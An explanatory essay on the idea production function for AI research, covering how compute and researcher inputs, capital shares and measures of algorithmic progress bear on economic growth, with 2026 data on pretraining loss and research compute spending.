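# The Idea Production Function for AI Research: Capital Intensity and Economic Growth

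## What an idea production function is and why capital matters in it

An idea production function is an equation for how fast research produces new knowledge, given the researchers, the capital they use and the knowledge already available to them. Capital here means durable goods that people build to produce other things, which in research include microscopes, particle accelerators and computers. Growth economists use such equations because in most of their models new ideas raise living standards over the long run, so the models need to explain where ideas come from.

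Capital was a side issue for much of that literature's history. It has become central with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, because machine learning researchers depend so heavily on compute, meaning computing work counted in arithmetic operations. A society can use its savings to build more computers, and it can build more as it gets richer, whereas the pool of potential scientists grows roughly with population. This raises the question of whether progress would speed up if research relied more on machines and less on people.

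In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022 preprint, published in Research Policy in 2024), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated an idea production function for computer vision, the part of machine learning that deals with images. They concluded that a lab spending its money well would put 29% to 44% of it into compute, a larger share than most sciences devote to capital. From this they argued that wide use of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) in research could permanently raise economic growth. Both the estimate and the growth argument depend on one equation.

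### The equation, one term at a time

Ȧ = B K^β L^γ A^θ

A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually let A stand for productivity (how much output an economy gets from given inputs) or for a narrower measure of technical performance, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The dot denotes a rate of change, so Ȧ is the new knowledge that arrives each year, and Ȧ/A is the percentage growth rate of knowledge.

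L is researcher input, and its exponent γ is the researcher elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else is held fixed. If γ is 0.4, a 1% increase in researchers raises the amount of new knowledge produced per year by about 0.4%. If γ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers yields less than double the ideas. One common explanation is duplication, where several teams pursue the same result.

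K is research capital, and β is its elasticity, here the compute elasticity. Some evidence from outside computing supports including this term in the equation. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Helmers and Overman on the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense X-rays for studying materials. Helmers and Overman found that after it opened, nearby scientists published more relative to scientists elsewhere in the country.

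A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on what they already know. Its exponent θ is the knowledge elasticity. Past discoveries can make the next one easier, since a chemist with a good textbook starts far ahead of one without. They can also make it harder, since people tend to make the easy discoveries first. θ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is. B is a constant that accounts for units and all other factors.

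For example, suppose β = 0.2, γ = 0.4 and θ = 0.5 in a field that has 1,000 units of knowledge and adds 100 a year.

| Change | New knowledge per year | Growth rate of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10.0% |
| Compute doubles | 115 | 11.5% |
| Researchers double | 132 | 13.2% |
| Compute and researchers both double | 152 | 15.2% |
| Knowledge doubles, compute and researchers stay the same | 141 | 7.1% |

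In the bottom row, the field finds more each year than it used to, but its growth rate has dropped because 141 new units are a smaller fraction of 2,000 than 100 were of 1,000. This happens whenever θ is below 1. Getting back to 10% would take 78% more of both compute and researchers, 2.4 times the researchers with the same compute, or 5.7 times the compute with the same researchers.

### From Romer to Jones

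The equation builds on Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), work that later earned him a Nobel Prize. In the notation used here, his version sets β to 0 and both γ and θ to 1, which leaves Ȧ = B L A, where L measures the education and training of people in research. Romer deliberately left out machines. He thought it plausible that research uses relatively more skill and knowledge than manufacturing does, and he took this to the extreme to make the algebra tractable. He presumed that including capital would not change the basic dynamics as long as research remained more skill-intensive than manufacturing.

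Above all, Romer wanted to capture that knowledge is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A firm can use a disk drive design in ten factories at once, but an engineer can work in only one place at a time. Because knowledge is nonrival, each researcher in the equation works with the whole stock A. In Romer's example, an engineer in 1990 is more productive than an equally educated engineer in 1890 because the later engineer can use solutions to design problems found over the intervening century.

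Setting θ to 1 makes the growth rate Ȧ/A = B L, so a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running down.

It also follows that doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a version of Romer's model in which θ is below 1. A fixed research workforce then produces growth that fades, so steady growth needs an ever larger workforce and, in the end, a growing population. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research that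 people inside the model choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. They usually study it on a balanced growth path, a state in which every variable grows at its own constant percentage rate. On this path, inputs rise just fast enough to cancel the drag in the bottom row of the table.

The most thorough evidence for that drag comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it and tracked this ratio, which they call research productivity, over decades. It fell nearly everywhere they looked, though it would have stayed flat if Romer's equation held. Keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The multiple depends on whose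 spending counts as chip research, and the paper's 2017 working version gives alternatives from 8 to 26 for the whole industry. For the US economy, that version reports a 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s and a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, which did not speed up growth; the slowdown in productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

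The size of the drag varies enormously. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts these results into exponents. If research effort has an elasticity of 1, the aggregate US figures correspond to a θ of about −2, and Moore's Law to a θ of about 0.8. Doubling the stock of knowledge cuts the yearly flow of new knowledge to a quarter if θ is −2, but raises it by 74% if θ is 0.8. Using one field's θ to make predictions about another is therefore risky, but any growth forecast that uses this equation has to choose a value.

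Bloom and colleagues measure research input by dividing research spending by the wage of a graduate, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as if it had hired more scientists. This is sound for their purpose, and they show why it still works when equipment is an input to research. But the measure would not change if a lab replaced half its scientists with computers at the same total cost. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that a study of software progress that counts only researchers may miss the contribution of growing compute for experiments. Estimating what capital contributes therefore requires including K and L separately.

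### Why it matters that machines accumulate

Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models they revised in 2025, that capital accumulates with output but labour does not. When the research equation includes capital (K), this creates a loop. New knowledge raises output, people save part of the extra output, and some of the saving goes into research machines, which produce more knowledge.

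The strength of the loop depends on β. If knowledge is 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, output and eventually the capital stock also end up 10% higher in the standard model. The additional research capital then raises the flow of new ideas by about 1.9% if β is 0.2, or about 3.9% if β is 0.4. Existing knowledge thus helps research both directly, through θ, and indirectly, by increasing the capital available for research. Its full exponent is θ + β, or 0.7 with the round numbers above, so the drag on growth is milder than θ alone would suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that θ + β stays below 1, since otherwise growth would not settle at a steady rate.

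Researchers don't create such a loop in this model, because population growth doesn't depend on how rich people are. This difference supports a yes to the opening question. Besiroglu and colleagues prove that if a new way of doing research raises β, and lowers γ by no more than it raises β, the economy's growth rate permanently increases.

Putting more capital into research does not change β, which measures how much capital matters in producing ideas. A country that doubles the fraction of its capital in research, with β unchanged, gets a burst of discoveries and a higher level of knowledge, and then returns to its old growth rate. As long as θ + β is below 1, the loop magnifies growth in the number of researchers but does not replace it, so growth still fades towards zero in an economy with a constant population, however many computers it builds.

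Machines may have an advantage beyond accumulation because they also get better. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examine key sectors of the US economy task by task and find that the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They argue that automation's main benefit is moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They also find that the tasks left to people are weak links that limit the gains, so how readily machines can replace people matters as much as how fast the machines improve.

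### From elasticities to a capital share

Nobody observes β and γ directly, but budgets are easier to come by, and a short derivation connects the two. Let a lab pay r for each unit of compute and w for each researcher, and let each new idea be worth p. The lab keeps adding compute until the last unit brings in just what it costs. Economists call the contribution of that last unit its marginal product, and differentiating the equation with respect to K gives it as βȦ/K. So

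r = pβȦ/K, and therefore rK = βpȦ.

The same reasoning for researchers gives wL = γpȦ. Total spending is the sum, (β + γ)pȦ, and the fraction that goes to capital is

rK / (rK + wL) = β / (β + γ).

With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the capital share is one third, so a lab with $30 million spends $10 million on compute and $20 million on people.

The value of an idea cancels out, so the derivation doesn't have to assume a competitive market for ideas. That assumption would be awkward, because Romer showed that firms cannot recover the cost of making nonrival ideas under ordinary price-taking competition. The derivation assumes only that the lab takes wages and compute prices as given and gets its results as cheaply as it can. Even this can fail if sellers ration scarce chips or a university gives its staff free time on a shared cluster, and the budget will then be a poor guide to the elasticities.

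The formula also depends on the multiplicative form of the equation, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. That form fixes how readily compute replaces researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which labs increase compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. In a Cobb-Douglas function σ is 1, so labs use 1% more compute per researcher and the split of the budget doesn't change. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and compute's share of the budget grows as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute's share shrinks as it gets cheaper. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives matrix inversion as an example of complements, since computers do it very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

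Trammell and Korinek use 33% for capital's share in the economy as a whole, so a research field with a share of 29% to 44% would be about as capital-intensive as ordinary production. Romer presumed that capital makes little difference to the dynamics, but only when research relies clearly more on skill than production does. A field with a capital share in this range may not meet that condition.

### Three meanings of "capital-intensive"

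"Capital-intensive" can mean a high share of spending on capital, a large amount of compute per researcher, or a high compute elasticity. These often go together, but not always. The table compares four imaginary labs. Each pays $200,000 a year per researcher, buys compute by the chip-hour (one hour's use of one processor), and splits its budget according to the formula.

| Lab | β | γ | Price per chip-hour | Compute share of spending | Chip-hours per researcher | Gain from doubling compute |
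|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.4 | $2.00 | 33% | 50,000 | 15% |
| Cheap chips | 0.2 | 0.4 | $0.20 | 33% | 500,000 | 15% |
| Hard field | 0.1 | 0.2 | $2.00 | 33% | 50,000 | 7% |
| Staff matter less | 0.2 | 0.1 | $2.00 | 67% | 200,000 | 15% |

The cheap-chips lab gives each researcher ten times as much compute as the baseline lab, so it is far more capital-intensive by that measure. Its budget shares are the same as the baseline lab's, so it is no more capital-intensive by share of spending, and its elasticities are also the same. The hard-field lab has the same spending and chip-hours as the baseline lab but gets half the benefit from more compute.

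The last row shows why a high capital share alone does not establish that growth will speed up. Here compute takes two thirds of the budget, twice the baseline share, only because researchers contribute less; an extra chip is no more useful than before. If a whole economy's research moved from the baseline to this condition, with θ at 0.5, the model's long-run growth rate would halve. To conclude that growth will speed up, one also has to know that β rose by at least as much as γ fell.

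Computers in the wider economy show that the quantity of capital per worker can grow without a comparable rise in its share of value added. Firms use vastly more computing power per worker than they did forty years ago. Yet in a chart from Jones's slides for a talk with the same title as his 2026 paper, information technology's share of value added stays between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025, because falling prices offset the growth in quantity. In an earlier set of slides, hosted by the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones takes this as a sign that σ is below 1. That inference concerns the whole economy and may not apply to research labs, but it is a reason not to treat a large amount of hardware as proof of a high elasticity.

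### Research on AI and research that uses AI

The term "AI research" is also ambiguous. It can mean research on AI, such as trying to build a program that recognises objects in photographs more accurately, where the new knowledge is a better program. It can also mean research in fields such as chemistry, medicine or chip design that uses AI as a tool, which Besiroglu and colleagues call AI-augmented R&D. Their conclusions about economic growth concern AI-augmented R&D, but their data come entirely from research on AI, namely published models for two standard computer-vision tasks, classifying images and locating objects in them.

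Applying a β from computer vision to other fields is an extrapolation, and the argument for it rests on similarities between deep-learning systems. Systems in different fields share much of their design, and some designs, notably the transformer, work well on text, images and molecules. Error also falls with added compute along similar curves across many kinds of data. If compute is productive because of the technique rather than the subject, a β from computer vision should also be informative about protein structure.

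That argument is fair for training models but weaker for whole research projects, because a biologist who uses a neural network still has to grow cells and run assays, and the vision data don't measure how much of biology neural networks leave unchanged. Scarce data may be another obstacle. Vision researchers have over a million labelled images, while determining a single protein structure can take long and costly laboratory work. Besiroglu and colleagues show that if data and compute are complements, extra compute achieves less where data are scarce. They expect that someone will pay to gather the data if a research problem is valuable enough. That may well be right, but β in those fields then depends on spending that has yet to happen.

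In both kinds of research described so far, people are the L in the equation and compute is the equipment they use. If AI systems take over the researchers' work, compute also enters the equation as labour, and the exponent γ applies to an input that people can manufacture. The loop from knowledge to output to machines then runs through both inputs, so the case for faster growth depends on γ as well as β.

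## Measuring what AI research produces

Estimating β and γ requires a number for Ȧ, the flow of new knowledge. Machine learning is a good field in which to look for one because researchers test their programs on benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems with known answers, and publish the scores, so outsiders can compare work from different laboratories. Converting a score into an amount of knowledge is harder, and different methods give quite different estimates for the same years.

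### Benchmark accuracy

Besiroglu and colleagues start from accuracy, the fraction of answers a program gets right. Accuracy stops at 100%, whereas the stock of knowledge in a growth model has no ceiling, so they need a function that joins the two. They choose the logistic function,

P = A/(1 + A),

where P is accuracy as a fraction of 1. Solving for A gives P/(1 − P), the number of right answers per wrong answer. A program at 50% has an A of 1, a program at 80% has an A of 4, and at 99% A is 99. Knowledge can therefore keep growing while accuracy creeps towards its limit.

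The growth rate of knowledge then splits into two parts that anyone can work out from published scores:

Ȧ/A ≈ log(P₂/P₁) + log((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)).

Here P₁ is the old accuracy, P₂ is the new one, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is the proportional gain in accuracy and the second is the proportional cut in error. The table applies the formula to four improvements of five percentage points each, and its entries are rounded.

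| Accuracy before and after | Accuracy term | Error term | Growth in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 80% to 85% | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 94% to 99% | 0.05 | 1.79 | 1.84 |

Raising accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the remaining mistakes, so it counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Besiroglu and colleagues justify this weighting by saying that the hardest parts of innovation are making initial headway on a problem and perfecting the solution. They also show that the logistic link reproduces the familiar pattern of error falling as a power of compute. When accuracy is high, error is close to 1/A, so if A rises as a power of compute, error falls as the same power.

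These are decent reasons, but they don't single out the logistic function. Measuring only the proportional cut in error would also give more weight to late gains. It would rate the step from 80% to 85% accuracy at 2.7 times the step from 50% to 55%, compared with 1.7 times under the logistic measure.

The formula also needs a starting point, P₁. Besiroglu and colleagues survey the baseline models that papers of the time use for comparison, and set P₁ to the median performance of these models. If they used the same team's previous model instead, a newcomer who merely caught up with known methods would appear to have discovered a great deal. Machine-learning papers already report comparisons with baselines, and the gap between a new model and a standard baseline is close to what Ȧ means in growth theory, which is the amount a design adds to what everyone could already build on.

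The score depends heavily on the baseline. A model at 85% scores 0.35 against a baseline of 80%, but 0.64 against a baseline of 75%, so a team that wants its work to look good has a reason to choose a weak baseline. Taking the median across the literature limits how much any one team can gain this way, but it doesn't help if the whole field compares itself with outdated models.

Projects that used a lot of compute and achieved nothing are also unlikely to appear in these data. The sample includes only models whose creators reported enough detail to work out the training compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that such reporting is more common for models at the cutting edge.

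Accuracy also rises when a team trains a larger model with familiar methods, so the estimates depend on whether such gains count as ideas. Many researchers therefore prefer a measure that tries to remove the effect of bigger training runs.

### Algorithmic efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capabilities. If reaching that level took 10²⁰ operations in one year and better methods cut this to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ two years later, efficiency has risen fourfold, regardless of spending over that period. The measure has no upper limit, so it does not need a logistic link.

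The most direct way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and measure how much less compute newer methods need to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hernandez and Brown on AlexNet, the 2012 program with which deep learning first beat other techniques at classifying images. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

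That second comparison uses pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers then train the model further, including through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data from hundreds of published language models to fit an equation relating loss to model size, amount of data and time. They estimated algorithmic progress as the improvement over time after allowing for size and data. It came to about 2.8 times a year, which halves the compute needed to reach a given loss every eight months, and about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade up to 2023.

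Estimates for the whole training process are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. One reason for the difference is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that this change was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. The effect on the annual rate depends on how many years the gain is spread over. Two years would raise the rate from 2.8 times a year to about 9, while five years would raise it only to about 4.5.

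### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at any budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption while trying to identify which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component of a program and measure how much worse it performs. In a small transformer, they swapped individual components for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, but the actual advantage with everything combined was 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for inventions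 they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small compute budgets.

The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, a transformer without the refinements introduced in or after 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, which suggests that those refinements save about the same fraction of compute regardless of the amount used.

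Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7, which also varies with scale. All the innovations together give a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

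The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. It is encouraging, though, that at 2017 budgets the experiments imply a 77-fold gain from the transformer, not far from the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to it.

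Ho and colleagues had considered scale dependence and left it out. They tried versions of their equation in which the rate of improvement with scale could change over time, and the data suggested that it had barely changed. A version in which this was the only kind of algorithmic progress predicted new data about as well as versions with no progress. However, they could only use models that people had chosen to train, and most developers had probably given up on LSTMs by the time budgets became large. A controlled experiment doesn't have this gap. Gundlach and colleagues' work is therefore good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence of its size in 2023.

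Scale dependence is a serious complication for an idea production function. If a known method saves more compute in larger training runs, measured efficiency rises as labs scale up training, even when researchers find nothing new. The training compute of notable models has been growing about fourfold a year. A regression could then credit researchers, or their experiments, with gains that came from larger training runs. The same error would inflate the estimated returns to research effort, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to judge whether automated research would speed itself up.

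### The loss records of 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had to work mostly from published models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its models on a fixed sample of company code that they hadn't seen in training. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a 2026 model that began solving open problems in mathematics. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

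METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Two straight lines fitted to the record show loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow, as each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

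Bigger training runs and better methods both lower loss, and OpenAI published the losses without the compute used to reach them, so the losses alone do not show that research output rose sevenfold. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing the research.

Gains can also appear later than the research that produced them. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 then incorporated two years of research at once. If so, the flat part of the curve understates research output in those years, and the steep part overstates it in 2026. The average fall from 2022 to 2026, about 0.06 a year, would be a better guide than either line. Comparing the 2026 gains with 2026 spending would make it look as if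 research had suddenly become far more productive.

The measurements may also be inconsistent. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Average loss per token can't be compared across such a change without a correction. thezvi doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but grants that it could be.

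In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. He compares loss with an index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models, taken from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article.

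| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3 on the index. OpenAI's researchers were developing reasoning models between GPT-4 and late 2025, but someone who measured output only by loss would conclude that they achieved little in that period.

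Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. This is useful because estimates of algorithmic efficiency divide by training compute, so outsiders who overestimate the compute of recent models will underestimate recent progress. But an upper limit doesn't show how fast training compute grew. It could have grown ninefold, from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and stayed below the limit.

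Kaplan's account does not necessarily conflict with the finding that most efficiency gains came from methods that need scale, because the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stop at innovations from 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. A final training run can also be cheap even if the research behind it was expensive. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with labs spending heavily on experiments to find methods that then save compute in training.

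### Papers, patents and productivity

Outside machine learning, economists often have to count papers or patents. These counts exist for almost every field, which makes them useful for comparisons, but they give large and small advances equal weight. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithmic efficiency gain, yet a paper count would weight it no more than a minor adjustment. Counts also miss work that companies keep secret, such as a training method that a lab neither publishes nor patents.

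Weighting papers by citations helps a little, but citations measure attention as much as merit. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study by Bianchini and colleagues, which found that papers using deep learning received more citations on average but combined earlier work in less novel ways. Whether deep learning improved those papers therefore depends on whether one judges them by citations or by novelty.

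Productivity statistics are closest to what growth economists care about, but they are the most indirect measure of research output. A discovery raises productivity only once firms use it, and by then many other things have changed, so no one can divide a year's productivity growth among individual research projects.

The computer-vision estimates define A as the ratio of right to wrong answers, whereas a growth model defines it as productivity. Suppose that productivity rises as a fixed power φ of the first A. Its growth rate is then φ times the growth rate of A. B absorbs the constant φ, so β, γ and the capital share do not change, but θ − 1 becomes (θ − 1)/φ. If θ is 0.5 in the benchmark's units and φ is also 0.5, θ is 0 in units of productivity, and the drag from existing knowledge is twice as strong. The estimated capital share can therefore still hold for productivity even when a growth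 forecast that uses the benchmark's θ would be badly wrong. If φ varies as technology improves, β may not carry over either.

### What to check in an output series

Saturation is the easiest fault to spot. Once programs solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores no longer show which programs are better. METR estimates how long a software task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

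A hidden ceiling causes a similar problem at lower scores. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, so a perfect program would score 95%. The logistic measure values a rise from 90% to 92% at 0.25. But the program has removed two fifths of its avoidable mistakes, and a measure that allowed for the true ceiling would give 0.53. Loss has a similar problem because its floor is unknown. Text is never fully predictable, and OpenAI says it doesn't know the lowest achievable loss. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 closes 13% of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.50, and 40% if it is 0.70.

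Recalculating the series with a different reference model can show whether it depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues do this for a sequence of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Changing the training budget also reveals dependence on scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate that all the algorithmic progress they cover might come to 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's Law would bring in ten years.

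Establishing whether a series tracks useful capability is harder, and the best available test is to compare it with other series. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities began improving faster at about the time reasoning models appeared, but an index based on one coding benchmark, WeirdML V2, shows no speed-up. That benchmark gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on those conditions. The speed-up may therefore partly reflect what developers chose to train for.

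In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argues that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this kind of gap, because AI systems could become much better at the narrow job of optimising other AI systems without improving much at most of the work people pay for. An output series based on AI research tasks would then show an acceleration that hardly appeared in the rest of the economy.

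## Measuring compute and researcher input

Machine-learning papers nearly always report accuracy, but many omit the compute used, and none report how much skill went into the work. Anyone estimating an idea production function therefore has to infer both inputs, K and L, from indirect evidence. Errors in those inputs carry over into the estimates of β and γ.

### Two ways to count training operations

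Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the two methods that Besiroglu and colleagues used to estimate the training compute of their computer-vision models. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI development.

The first method works from the network's architecture. To make a prediction, a network passes numbers forward through its connections, and each connection costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the result, the training program works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. So

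training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × training examples × passes through the data.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a more recent guide, applies this to the first transformer, a translation model from 2017. Its layers add up to 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token in a forward pass. It was trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. The guide also gives a shortcut for language models, six operations per parameter per token. For this model, which has 213 million parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, so the choice of formula alone can change an estimate by more than a third.

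The second method works from hardware and running time:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The guide's example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The total compute is therefore about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at 30% utilisation, or 1.35 × 10²² at 50%.

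Utilisation is usually a guess. Epoch AI measured rates of 30% to 75% for vision networks on single chips, and most of the PhD students it asked did not try to optimise their training runs. If universities use their chips less efficiently than companies, applying one rate to both overstates academic compute relative to corporate compute. When authors don't name their chip, Epoch AI suggests using the average speed of the chips in that year's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues averaged the estimates from different methods to reduce such errors.

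Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by the range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When only the utilisation rate is unreported, the range is a factor of three in either direction. For GPT-4 it is a factor of 31, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

Random errors in an input make its estimated elasticity too low. Besiroglu and colleagues expect small errors to have little effect because the compute in their data varies over several orders of magnitude. This argument is good for image classification, where compute spans four orders of magnitude, but weaker for object detection, where it spans two. Suppose that true compute is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, and that 90% of estimates are within a factor of three of the true value. In a regression on compute alone, the estimated β would then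 be about 94% of its true value for image classification and 80% for object detection. If 90% of estimates were instead within a factor of ten, these figures would fall to 78% and 47%. Including researcher input and the year in the regression increases the bias, because less of the variation in compute is then independent of the other variables.

For secretive companies, Epoch AI also infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. An idea production function can't use these estimates, because benchmark performance would then appear on both sides of the equation. Epoch AI advises users to exclude the estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks depend on compute.

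### Compute outside the final training run

Besiroglu and colleagues count only the compute used in the final training run, which produced the published model. This excludes the many smaller trials that researchers usually run first to choose settings and test ideas. It also excludes the compute that companies use to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release.

For large companies, the omitted part is most of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went to final training runs of released models. The total comes from press reports on investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The documents date from September 2024,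 so they include a projection for the last quarter.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's research compute spending.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

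| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

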